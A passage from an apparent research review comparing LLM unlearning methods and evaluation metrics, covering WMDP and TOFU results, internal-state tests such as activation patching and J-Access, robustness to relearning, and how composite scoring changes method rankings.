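|---|---|---|---|---|
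| MMLU | Llama-3-8B | Multiple choice | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-14B | Multiple choice | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MathQA | Qwen2.5-14B | Multiple choice | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-14B | Written | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval | Qwen2.5-14B | Written | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The two maths tests make the clearest comparison, because they cover similar subject matter in different formats. NPO scores 2 points below RMU on MathQA, where the model picks an answer, and 90 points below on GSM8K, where it has to write one out. Since the MathQA scores are so close, NPO's zero on GSM8K probably reflects damage to the model's writing more than to its mathematical ability, though a user would find the model useless for maths either way.

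Both MMLU and the written tests show that NPO does more damage than RMU, but they differ on how much. Fan and colleagues describe the multiple-choice utility of the two families as comparable, which is fair for Qwen, but on Llama the MMLU gap is 14 points. Pan and Wang found a larger gap with the same Llama model. The original model scored 57.36% on MMLU, RMU scored 55.22%, and NPO scored 27.70%, close enough to guessing that MMLU alone shows the damage. Adding either of two standard terms to protect the retain set raised NPO's score only to 28.44% or 29.97%.

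Pan and Wang's results also show that the multiple-choice forgetting score can barely distinguish between unlearned models. All seven of their unlearned Llama models scored between 25.06% and 27.18% on the biology questions, a spread small enough to be mostly noise, while the same models' MMLU scores ranged from 24.81% to 55.22%.

DPO ranks differently on the two kinds of utility test. Fan and colleagues report that its MMLU accuracy is not clearly better than that of the divergence-driven methods, but its GSM8K and IFEval scores remain close to the original model's. IDK+AP has a similar aim to DPO but does much worse on utility. Fan and colleagues suspect that it forces the refusal too strictly, and a short period of DPO training beforehand did improve its utility. TAR also does much worse than RMU on the written tests, so its entailment score of zero may have the same cause as NPO's.

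The utility result replicates more convincingly on Qwen than the forgetting result does. RMU forgets slightly more than NPO on multiple choice (0.32 against 0.36) but slightly less on written answers (0.34 against 0.28). The two tests therefore rank the methods in opposite order, but the gap in entailment scores on written answers is 0.06, compared with 0.14 on Llama. NPO's GSM8K score is near zero on Qwen, even though its entailment score on hazardous questions is no longer near zero.

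### Evidence from other studies

Two other studies support the finding about utility but provide less evidence about how the methods rank on forgetting. *RA²* (2026), which introduces a method of the same name, reports the written answers that models unlearned on WMDP gave to harmless MMLU-type questions. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or GradDiff produced degenerate text throughout, as one would expect from Fan and colleagues' account of the divergence-driven family.

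The RMU model did better, but it had a weakness that ordinary MMLU testing would miss. Its answers' word overlap (ROUGE-L) with the original model's was 49.16 on one set of questions and 27.96 on another set, in which WMDP material preceded the questions. The RA² model's overlap fell much less, from 49.00 to 43.73, so the second set being harder to match can't fully explain RMU's drop. RMU's good utility scores may therefore depend on keeping hazardous topics out of the prompt.

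*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) compares question formats directly, but for scientific claims rather than hazardous knowledge. On the retain set, performance fell most on fill-in-the-blank questions and least on multiple choice, which again suggests that multiple choice understates damage. On the forget set, both formats showed less forgetting than true-or-false questions did, which doesn't support the idea that multiple choice always exaggerates forgetting.

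### Does the order survive robustness tests?

Fan and colleagues also measured how much of the target knowledge returned after three kinds of change to the weights: relearning (further training on the forget set), fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision). Lower scores mean less knowledge returned. For Qwen, whether NPO or RMU scores lower depends on the test.

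| Condition | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning (multiple choice) | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| After quantisation | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| After unrelated fine-tuning (three tasks) | 0.53 to 0.70 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| After relearning | 0.69 | 0.79 |

RMU stays ahead after quantisation and unrelated fine-tuning, but falls behind after relearning. The pattern on Llama is similar. Among methods with no special protection against later changes, the divergence-driven ones generally resist relearning best, as their multiple-choice scores would predict. However, NPO does worse than RMU after unrelated fine-tuning. Quantisation leaves NPO and RMU almost tied on Llama, as they were before. The variants built for robustness usually improve on the methods they extend, but RMU+LAT does not.

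Adversarial prompts change the input but not the weights, yet their results resemble those for relearning more than those for unrelated fine-tuning. Divergence-driven methods resist these prompts better than representation misalignment does, though Fan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the damaged models write so poorly. Among rejection-based methods, IDK+AP is nearly unaffected, while ELM has almost no resistance. IDK+AP also ranks above DPO in overall robustness, even though it ranks last of the twelve methods on forgetting and utility combined.

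Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks also provides evidence about whether NPO removed the knowledge, because it doesn't teach biosecurity again, as relearning could. The tasks were solving maths problems, judging whether a passage is positive or negative, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. NPO's score on the hazardous questions still rose from 0.36 to as much as 0.70, so much of the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

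## Do tests of a model's internals agree with tests of its output?

Fine-tuning can reveal that an unlearned model kept more knowledge than its answers suggested, but it also changes the model. Several groups have instead looked for leftover knowledge in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. These tests agree with tests of output about methods that barely changed the model, but they often disagree about other methods. Different internal tests can also disagree with each other.

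### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee, Kim and Jo, whose privacy scores for TOFU appeared above, built their Unlearning Depth Score on activation patching. They copy a hidden state from another model into the original model while both read the same text, then measure how much the original model's predictions change. If the copied state still contains a fact it was meant to forget, the original model can use it to predict the answer; otherwise, the prediction gets worse.

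They give the model each TOFU question with its correct answer and score only the tokens that state the fact, such as "Historical Fiction", not the stock phrasing around them.

They begin with hidden states from the retain model, which never saw the fact. Replacing one layer at a time, they record the average fall in the log-probability of the fact's $T$ tokens:

$$\Delta_l^{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t - s_{t,l}^{\text{retain}}\right)$$

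Here $s_t$ is the original model's log-probability for token $t$, and $s_{t,l}^{\text{retain}}$ is the value after the retain model's state replaces the original model's state at layer $l$. A large drop means that, at that layer, the original model's state contains some information about the fact and the retain model's state lacks it. Lee, Kim and Jo keep the layers where the drop exceeds 0.05, about 11 of the 16 on average.

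They then repeat the procedure with states from the unlearned model and divide one fall by the other:

$$r_l = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{retain}}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The clip turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. The depth score for a question is the average of these ratios, with more weight on layers that carry more of the fact:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{retain}}\, r_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{retain}}}$$

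A score of 0 means the original model can still recover the fact from the unlearned model's states, and 1 means it does no better than it would with the retain model's states. A model's overall score is the average over questions. This metric ranked first in Lee, Kim and Jo's own comparison of 20 metrics.

One of the paper's checks suggests that a copied state does little to disrupt the original model just because it comes from a separately trained model. Such disruption would make the score partly a measure of unfamiliarity rather than missing knowledge. A separately trained model that had missed 2 of the 20 forgotten authors scored 0.153, and another that had missed 10 scored 0.496. These scores are close to the 0.10 and 0.50 that missing knowledge alone would predict.

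### One answer, two internal readings

Logit lens is a simpler internal test. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and puts it straight through the model's final decoding step, skipping the layers in between. Lee, Kim and Jo turned it into a score with the same weighted average, using the original model's decoding step throughout. They then compared the two tests on a model unlearned with IdkDPO, for an answer whose fact was "historical fiction". The columns below give the fall in log-probability for every other layer:

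| Layer | Retain model: logit lens | Retain model: patching | Unlearned model: logit lens | Unlearned model: patching | Ratio: logit lens | Ratio: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | below 0.05 | 0.250 | | 0.667 | |
| 7 | 0.312 | 0.053 | 0.812 | −0.059 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 1.375 | 0.346 | 1.375 | 0.039 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 1.250 | 0.838 | 2.062 | 0.088 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 0.926 | 1.299 | 2.465 | 0.299 | 1.000 | 0.230 |
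| 15 | 1.713 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

Over all layers, logit lens gives 0.801, which suggests the fact is mostly gone, while patching gives 0.209, which suggests it is mostly intact. The layers in the table alone give similar figures. For patching, their weighted ratios add up to 0.862 and their weights to 4.249, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.20. The same calculation for logit lens gives 0.76.

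Lee, Kim and Jo attribute the gap to a shift in how the unlearned model represents the fact. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the decoding step reads a fact from the first. If unlearning moves the fact to the second number, logit lens won't find it. But logit lens skips layers that patching keeps, and those layers may use both numbers, so the fact can still reach the output.

The logit-lens figures support this explanation. At layer 13, the unlearned model's state lowers the log-probability by 2.465, compared with 0.926 for the state of a model that never saw the fact. The fact's absence alone wouldn't produce such a large drop. Clipping reduces the ratio of the two drops from 2.7 to 1, which hides the excess.

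Layer 15 is the last layer, so there are no more layers to skip and the two tests give identical results. The fall of 0.436 means that each token of the fact keeps about 65% of its original probability on average, compared with 18% for the retain model. Unless unlearning also changed the decoding step, a tester who supplied the opening of the answer would see nearly the same fall in the IdkDPO model's own output. An ordinary answer-probability test would then have agreed with patching, and the misleading test in this example was an internal one.

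### Does depth change the order of methods?

IdkNLL did badly on both kinds of test, but only the depth score distinguished between its configurations. They all scored about zero on membership inference, while their depth scores ranged from 0.039 to 0.253.

Even that range should be read with caution, because a few questions can account for much of a model's average. In one IdkNLL model with an average depth of 0.076, yes-or-no questions scored 0.624 and every other type scored below 0.05. The 21 yes-or-no questions are only 6% of the total but contribute almost half of the average. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that the trained reply, "I don't know", works as a negation of a yes-or-no answer but has no connection to a name or a book title.

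Across all eight methods, the two tests give fairly different orders. The table sets depth beside the privacy scores from earlier, for configurations that Lee, Kim and Jo chose without using depth:

| Method | Membership-inference score (rank) | Depth score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| AltPO | 0.952 (1) | 0.816 (2) |
| NPO | 0.875 (2) | 0.619 (6) |
| SimNPO | 0.816 (3) | 0.739 (3) |
| GradDiff | 0.789 (4) | 0.515 (7) |
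| IdkDPO | 0.757 (5) | 0.686 (4) |
| RMU | 0.711 (6) | 0.667 (5) |
| UNDIAL | 0.091 (7) | 0.871 (1) |
| IdkNLL | 0.000 (8) | 0.251 (8) |

The rank correlation between these columns is only about 0.24, but it rises to 0.61 without UNDIAL. Over-unlearning could explain UNDIAL's odd pair of scores. The depth score is capped at 1, so it can't penalise a model for going past the retain model, but the membership-inference score can.

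Lee, Kim and Jo propose the harmonic mean of the two scores as the measure of privacy. When they included it in an overall score with memorisation and utility, only NPO and SimNPO changed places. This makes the two tests seem to agree more than they do, because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower score. UNDIAL's scores of 0.091 and 0.871 have a harmonic mean of 0.16, so its high depth score could hardly improve its position.

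Whether SimNPO overtakes NPO depends on tuning. When Lee, Kim and Jo also used depth to choose the configuration, the best NPO model used a higher learning rate. Its depth rose by 0.199 to about 0.82, above the 0.739 of the SimNPO model that had overtaken it.

### A second internal test on TOFU

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested 398 public TOFU models with a different internal measure, J-Access. They ask about a forgotten author without giving the name, and keep only the questions for which the model doesn't produce the name itself. They then check whether part of the name is among the ten tokens that the middle-to-late layers most strongly support. To avoid the problem with logit lens, they first pass each hidden state through a linear approximation of the layers that follow. If $A$ is the share of questions for which a name appears, the score is

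$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retain}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retain}}}$$

The original model scores 1 on J-Access and the retain model scores 0, so lower is better. The median across the 398 models was 0.69, and 85% of them gave more access to the names than the retain model did. Models with similar output scores had very different J-Access scores, even when they came from the same method.

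J-Access and depth agree fairly well across individual models, with a correlation of −0.72 (negative because their scales run in opposite directions). But they do not necessarily rank methods alike. The median J-Access scores are 0.00 for NPO, 0.59 for IdkDPO, 0.62 for GradDiff and SimNPO, 0.75 for AltPO, 0.88 for RMU and UNDIAL, and 1.00 for IdkNLL. The ranking of methods by these medians has a correlation of zero with the depth column above.

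The medians cover many configurations, but the depth column has one tuned model per method, so the two aren't directly comparable. Configuration clearly matters a lot, though. Song and colleagues report a depth of 0.97 for one group of GradDiff models and 0.34 for another. A single internal score for GradDiff therefore means little unless the study also states the configuration.

They also tested whether leftover access has practical consequences by retraining unlearned models on some of the forgotten authors and asking about the others. Models with higher J-Access needed fewer training steps to recover (correlation −0.70). J-Access also predicted how many answers came back, though more weakly (0.35), and controlling for forget quality and Model Utility barely changed this (0.33). The internal test therefore seems to add information beyond the output scores.

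J-Access could not predict which answers would come back. Two versions of it scored 0.504 and 0.555, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the model's output probability for the answer scored 0.582. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disrupts a shared route for retrieving facts, so retraining on a few facts can reopen it for others. On this account, an internal test could be useful for ranking whole models but still predict individual answers poorly.

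Using J-Access as a training target also failed. Penalizing the score during training lowered it from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that came back after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. Depth barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.76. The penalty apparently made the names harder for J-Access to detect without removing them from the models.

### Internal tests outside language models

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that unlearning should make a model's hidden states resemble those of a retrained model, because output tests can miss recoverable traces. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, measured this resemblance, mainly in small classifiers for tables of data. Their main metric uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction. For each record $x$, they compare the unlearned model's last hidden state, $h_u(x)$, with the retrained model's, $h_r(x)$:

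$$M_2 = \underset{x \in \text{forget}}{\text{mean}}\ \cos\big(h_u(x), h_r(x)\big) - \underset{x \in \text{retain}}{\text{median}}\ \cos\big(h_u(x), h_r(x)\big)$$

A negative value means that the forget records match the retrained model less closely than the retain records do. A second metric, $M_4$, needs no retrained model. It takes a forget record's similarity to its nearest retain record, $s_f(x)$, and finds the share of retain records whose own nearest-neighbour similarity, $s_r(x')$, is no higher:

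$$M_4(x) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x' \in R}\mathbf{1}\left[s_r(x') \le s_f(x)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the retain set. A forget record that blends in should score about 0.5.

Cosma and Finke applied four methods: gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set alone, one related to GradDiff, and one that trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the forget set. On average, all four passed a membership-inference test. But $M_2$ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and significantly so in 10.

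The study provides little evidence about rankings, because none of the three tests ($M_2$, $M_4$ and membership inference) could separate any pair of methods, although accuracy on the retain set did separate some. The methods could be equally good at forgetting, or the tests could be too insensitive to tell them apart. The $M_2$ gaps are also small, at most 0.005, and depend on how Cosma and Finke summarise the retain records. Using the mean instead of the median reversed the sign in 5 of the 12 cases.

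Differences did appear when whole people were removed from a model trained on photographs of faces. With the smallest forget set, $M_4$ was 0.94 before unlearning, and the disagreement method lowered it to 0.24. Gradient ascent and fine-tuning left it between 0.70 and 0.91 across the forget-set sizes. One method can therefore leave traces while another overshoots, but this result comes from one small image classifier.

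### Comparing everything the model might answer

Some failures that output tests miss can be detected without looking inside the model. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* that TOFU's forget quality is weak because it relies on fixed reference answers. After gradient ascent on 1% of TOFU, forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 on their logarithmic scale, where 0 is a perfect match with the retain model. Yet in their examples the model still repeated the forgotten answers word for word. Forget quality uses paraphrases of those answers, and it fell to −31.05 when they substituted the original wording.

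Their alternative, FADE, compares the full range of answers that two models might give to a question $c$:

$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x \mid c)}{p_u(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x \mid c)}{p_r(x \mid c)}\right]$$

Here $p_r$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities that the retain model and the unlearned model assign to answer $x$. Suppose only two answers are possible. If the retain model gives each a probability of 0.5 and the unlearned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, FADE is about 0.88. If both models assign the same probabilities, FADE is 0. Cho and colleagues estimate each half of FADE from 100 sampled answers per question.

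None of the five unlearning methods tested on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B came close to the baseline, which was the FADE between retain models trained from different random seeds. NPO and DPO levelled off well short of it, and gradient ascent and GradDiff moved further from the retain model as unlearning went on.

One question is about the job of a forgotten author's father. The retain models guess plausible jobs, and three of them gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" a negative log-likelihood between 0.9 and 1.9 (lower means more probable). The NPO model gave it 29.9, and the gradient-ascent model gave it 2,112. In both of these models, unlearning had suppressed sensible guesses as well as the forgotten answer.

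Cho and colleagues found a similar conflict in image generators. After one method removed Monet's style, a classifier never detected it, but the model's FADE score worsened from 84.4 to 180.9. *TILDE* (2026) has since adopted FADE for image generators.

FADE and depth can reasonably disagree. If a model has completely lost a fact but replies "I don't know" where the retain model would have guessed, it could get a perfect depth score and a poor FADE score. As with over-unlearning, this visible difference from the retain model matters more for privacy than for hazardous knowledge.

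### Internal tests on hazardous knowledge

FADE needs a retain model, so it can't currently be used on WMDP, but the depth score might work there. Lee, Kim and Jo tried a version without the retain model, which averages the fall in log-probability when the unlearned model's states are patched into the original model. Across 150 TOFU models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.994 with that of the full version. However, its scores are no longer on a scale from 0 to 1 and have no upper limit, so a badly damaged model could rank first because its states disrupt the original model's predictions. Lee, Kim and Jo tested both versions only on TOFU, with short facts, so it isn't known whether they work for knowledge spread across pretraining data.

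Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, did test WMDP, but they measured selectivity rather than removal. For each weight $i$ in the model, they compute how strongly the loss on a set of texts $C$ responds to a small change in that weight:

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

They measure how much this pattern changes after unlearning, as a percentage of its original size. Their internal gap is the change on hazardous text minus the change on harmless text from the same fields. The matching output gap is the percentage fall in accuracy on WMDP minus the fall on MMLU questions about virology, college biology and computer security. A positive value for either gap means the method affected the hazardous material more.

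Across twelve methods on Llama-3.1-8B, the two gaps were essentially uncorrelated (−0.13). Three of the methods had barely changed the model and four had wrecked it, so selectivity means little for those seven. The other five are more informative:

| Method | Internal gap | Output gap |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | +1.01 | +20.5 |
| Adaptive-RMU | −0.19 | +4.7 |
| SimNPO | −5.06 | +9.1 |
| NPO | −6.18 | +13.0 |
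| DPO | −10.22 | +2.7 |

Four of the five methods look selective in tests of the model's answers but not in tests of its internals. The rankings agree more than the signs do. RMU is first and DPO last on both measures, and the rank correlation is 0.6, though five methods are too few to make this reliable. RMU's internal gap is also uncertain, because the 95% intervals for its two changes overlap.

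Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a change in sensitivity could reflect removal, suppression or a different way of expressing the same knowledge. Their relearning test supports this caution. RMU was the most selective of the five methods by both measures, yet brief retraining restored 27 percentage points of its accuracy on the hazardous questions. Only Adaptive-RMU regained more, at 30 points.

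## Does the way scores are combined decide the winner?

Tests of forgetting, privacy and utility often favour different methods, so researchers who want a single winner have to combine the results into one score. In the TOFU comparison by Dorna and colleagues, the same unlearned models are scored in several ways, and GradDiff ranks first, second or last of eight methods depending on whether the score includes privacy and which kind of average is used.

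### The SemEval competition

Dorna and colleagues based their composite on the scoring rules of a 2025 competition in the SemEval language-processing series. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Teams had to make a 7-billion-parameter model forget invented short stories, invented biographies containing details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. They submitted code, not finished models, and the organisers ran it on forget and retain sets that no team had seen. A team that had those sets in advance could have cheated by training a fresh model on the retain set alone.

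The composite is the ordinary average of three parts:

$$\text{SemEval score} = \frac{T + A + U}{3}, \qquad A = 1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$$

The task aggregate, $T$, is the harmonic mean of 12 scores. For each of the three kinds of text, in both the forget set and the retain set, one score measures how well the model completes a passage and another how well it answers questions about it. A higher $T$ is better, so the forget-set scores are presumably reversed before averaging. $A$ comes from a loss-based membership-inference attack and is highest when the attacker does no better than guessing. $U$ is accuracy on MMLU.

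The last column below recombines the same three parts with a harmonic mean:

| Team | Task aggregate | Membership inference | MMLU | Official score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.52 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.65 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.12 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.28 |
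| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.35 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0 |

SHA256 had the highest score but did not win, because the organisers also required a model to keep 75% of its original MMLU accuracy, which meant an MMLU score above 0.371. SHA256 scored 0.275 on MMLU, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), the team's paper, reports a 46% fall in MMLU accuracy.

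The average could not catch this by itself because its three parts are weighted equally but can change the score by different amounts. The threshold implies that the original model scored about 0.49 on MMLU. A method that destroyed all of that knowledge would still get about 0.25 by guessing, so its composite would fall by only 0.08, while completely failing the membership-inference test would lower it by 0.33. On the competition's smaller 1-billion-parameter model, the top five teams all had MMLU scores between 0.242 and 0.250, so a third of the composite was nearly the same for all of them.

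If the scores had been combined with a harmonic mean, SHA256 would have finished behind AILS-NTUA even without a threshold. But ZJUKLAB would have dropped from second to fourth among the five eligible teams, because its membership-inference score was so low.

That low score may reflect the test as much as the method. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, report that the same system scored 0.997 on membership inference in their own tests and 0.048 in the official run. The composite fell from 0.806 to 0.487, although its other two parts hardly changed. With the score from its own tests, ZJUKLAB would have won. The team suspects that a difference between the two datasets caused the drop. Its system merges one model that forgets too much (AUC 0.022) with another that forgets too little (AUC 0.818), aiming for an AUC of 0.5. A modest change in the data could plausibly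 move the merged model away from that target, and the formula penalises deviation in either direction.

Even the model that scored 0.806 had serious damage that the score did not reflect. Xu and colleagues found that it often answered with a string of sixes, including when they asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. On 50 common-knowledge questions, it scored 0.35, against 0.88 for the original model. Its MMLU score was almost unchanged at 0.480. This is another case of a multiple-choice test missing damage to written answers.

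### Adding privacy to the TOFU ranking

Dorna and colleagues say that they follow SemEval's procedure, but they replace the final average with a harmonic mean:

$$\text{TOFU composite} = \frac{3}{1/M + 1/P + 1/U}$$

$M$ and $P$ are the memorisation and privacy scores described earlier. $U$ is the harmonic mean of TOFU's Model Utility and a fluency score. The fluency score is based on a classifier that detects gibberish in the model's replies to prompts related to the forget set. Both scores are relative to the original model, so a model that loses nothing scores 1. Unlike SemEval, this method sets no minimum utility.

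They also publish a version without privacy, the harmonic mean of $M$ and $U$ alone. The third column of scores below applies SemEval's ordinary average to their three parts:

| Method | Without privacy (rank) | With privacy, harmonic mean (rank) | With privacy, ordinary average (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.87 (1) | 0.009 (8) | 0.59 (2) |
| AltPO | 0.76 (2) | 0.15 (joint 4) | 0.55 (3) |
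| IdkDPO | 0.71 (3) | 0.14 (7) | 0.52 (joint 5) |
| NPO | 0.69 (4) | 0.15 (joint 4) | 0.52 (joint 5) |
| RMU | 0.53 (5) | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (4) |
| SimNPO | 0.49 (6) | 0.53 (1) | 0.65 (1) |
| UNDIAL | 0.40 (7) | 0.42 (3) | 0.51 (7) |
| IdkNLL | 0.14 (8) | 0.15 (joint 4) | 0.39 (8) |

The first two rankings have a correlation of −0.63. Adding privacy reverses most of the order, as expected when methods that score well on memorisation tend to score poorly on privacy.

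Neither harmonic mean gives its parts equal influence. Without privacy, the ranking is identical to the ranking by memorisation alone, so utility has no effect on it. When privacy is included, the composite has a correlation of 0.95 with the privacy score, because a harmonic mean of three numbers can't exceed three times the lowest. AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO all score 0.06 for privacy, so their composite scores can't exceed about 0.18 however well they do on memorisation and utility. These three and IdkNLL are all within 0.01 of each other, so their order means very little.

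The ordinary average lets a high score make up for a low one. GradDiff's 0.97 for memorisation offsets its 0.003 for privacy, which lifts it from last place to second. The two rankings that include privacy have a correlation of only about 0.12, although SimNPO comes first in both. First place therefore depended mainly on whether privacy was counted, while most other places also depended on the kind of average.

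Averaging each method's ranks instead of its scores, to avoid these problems of scale, also puts SimNPO first, but the resulting order depends partly on which other methods the researchers included. GradDiff and RMU tie with an average rank of 5, and dropping IdkNLL from the comparison puts GradDiff ahead, although neither GradDiff nor RMU has changed.

### The same formula with different tuning

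Lee, Kim and Jo applied the same formula to the same eight methods, on the same benchmark and base model, before adding their depth score. AltPO scored highest (0.784), followed by NPO (0.752), SimNPO (0.733), IdkDPO (0.720), GradDiff (0.686), RMU (0.631), UNDIAL (0.088) and IdkNLL (0.000). This ranking has almost no correlation with Dorna's ranking that includes privacy (about −0.07).

The clearest difference between the two studies is that only Lee, Kim and Jo counted privacy when they chose a configuration for each method. The two searches also covered different settings. Dorna and colleagues tried three values for the strength of the preference penalty in NPO, IdkDPO and AltPO, and three for the strength of the random push in RMU. Lee, Kim and Jo kept these strengths fixed, but they tested every method after both 5 and 10 passes through the data, so each could be stopped early. Dorna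 and colleagues do not list the number of passes among the settings they varied.

Oddly, Lee, Kim and Jo's ranking is closer to Dorna's ranking *without* privacy, with a correlation of 0.62. This is probably because six of the eight methods score above 0.7 on privacy once it counts during tuning. Privacy then mainly separates those six from UNDIAL and IdkNLL, and the other two parts of the score affect the order among the six more.

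Dorna and colleagues have released the unlearned models from their study, so a researcher could fairly easily test how much of the disagreement comes from tuning by applying both selection rules to the same models and comparing the rankings. Until someone does, differences in tuning remain a possible explanation for some of the disagreement.

Both selection rules are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. Dorna's ranking is closer to what a developer without a retain model could expect in practice, so it is probably the one to use when choosing a method for a real system. Someone studying the methods themselves may learn more from Lee, Kim and Jo's ranking, which is closer to what each method can achieve when a retain model guides the tuning.

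### A close contest among multimodal methods

Open-MMUnlearning, Chen and colleagues' framework for models that process both images and text, takes an ordinary average of Forget Quality, Model Utility and robustness. Robustness is also an average of three scores: how well forgetting holds up after changes to the model, how well it holds up under altered or adversarial inputs, and how close membership-inference attacks come to random guessing. Membership inference therefore makes up a ninth of the composite, compared with a third in SemEval.

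Their comparison includes four methods designed for such models. MIP-Editor finds the paths of neurons that carry the target knowledge, blocks them and retrains only those neurons. MANU removes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. MMUnlearner selects weights on a similar basis and applies gradient ascent only to those, alongside ordinary training on the retain set. SMFA trains a small add-on to refuse forget-set questions, then deletes the parts that conflict with retained knowledge. KL, a more general method, is gradient ascent with a term that keeps the model's answers on the retain set close to the original model's.

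| Method | Forget Quality | Model Utility | Robustness | Ordinary average (rank) | Harmonic mean (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 (joint 1) | 0.589 (5) |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 (joint 1) | 0.612 (1) |
| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 (3) | 0.609 (2) |
| RMU | 0.707 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.632 (joint 4) | 0.592 (4) |
| MMUnlearner | 0.739 | 0.411 | 0.745 | 0.632 (joint 4) | 0.585 (6) |
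| NPO | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.757 | 0.630 (6) | 0.569 (7) |
| MANU | 0.684 | 0.439 | 0.758 | 0.627 (7) | 0.593 (3) |
| KL | 0.694 | 0.391 | 0.767 | 0.617 (8) | 0.566 (8) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 (9) | 0.171 (10) |
| SMFA | 0.712 | 0.148 | 0.778 | 0.546 (10) | 0.318 (9) |
| *Retain model* | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 | 0.603 |
| *Original model* | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 | 0.583 |

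GradDiff and MIP-Editor tie for first under the ordinary average, but GradDiff falls to fifth under a harmonic mean, calculated here from the published component scores. In the ordinary average, slightly more weight on Forget Quality would make GradDiff the sole winner, and slightly more on either of the other two components would put MIP-Editor first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on how the scores are combined.

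The two rankings agree much better than on TOFU, with a correlation of 0.79. The kind of average makes a large difference only when a method has one very low score, and eight of the ten methods have fairly similar profiles. The exceptions are gradient ascent and SMFA. SMFA scores zero on six of the seven general-ability tests, yet its ordinary average is only 0.10 below the winners'. Gradient ascent has the best robustness score, which Chen and colleagues think partly reflects a general inability to answer. A model that stops answering scores well on both Forget Quality and robustness, so the composite partly credits the same failure twice.

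Small gaps between methods' scores deserve little weight. Chen and colleagues chose each method's configuration using the same data on which they report Forget Quality and Model Utility, and they warn that the results may be optimistic. They also tuned the methods unequally, trying 3 configurations each for gradient ascent and MANU but 27 each for MIP-Editor, UNDIAL, NPO and RMU.

### Checking a composite with reference models

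The retain model and the original model offer a simple check on any composite. The retain model is the standard for successful unlearning, so it should finish at or near the top. The original model has forgotten nothing, so it should finish near the bottom, though perhaps above methods that have ruined the model. The table below applies the check to the composites above:

| Composite | Original model | Retain model | Methods above the retain model | Methods below the original model |
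|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU without privacy | 0.00 | about 0.47 | 6 of 8 | 0 |
| TOFU with privacy, harmonic mean | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| TOFU with privacy, ordinary average | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| Open-MMUnlearning, ordinary average | 0.622 | 0.638 | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Open-MMUnlearning, harmonic mean | 0.583 | 0.603 | 2 of 10 | 4 |

The TOFU composite without privacy fails, since six methods score higher than the retain model they are meant to imitate. Only four do in the published table, because it lists the retain model's score as 0.58, although the entries in that row give 0.47. The 0.58 matches the retain model's score with privacy included, so it was probably copied from the other table by mistake.

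Both versions of the composite that include privacy pass on Dorna's models, but the harmonic version seems to fail on those of Lee, Kim and Jo, who don't report a composite for the retain model. The retain model's privacy score is 1 by definition, and if its memorisation score is again about 0.31, its composite can't be much above 0.58. Six of their eight methods score higher, from RMU at 0.631 to AltPO at 0.784. The harmonic version passed on Dorna's models partly because none of Dorna's chosen configurations combined strong forgetting with good privacy.

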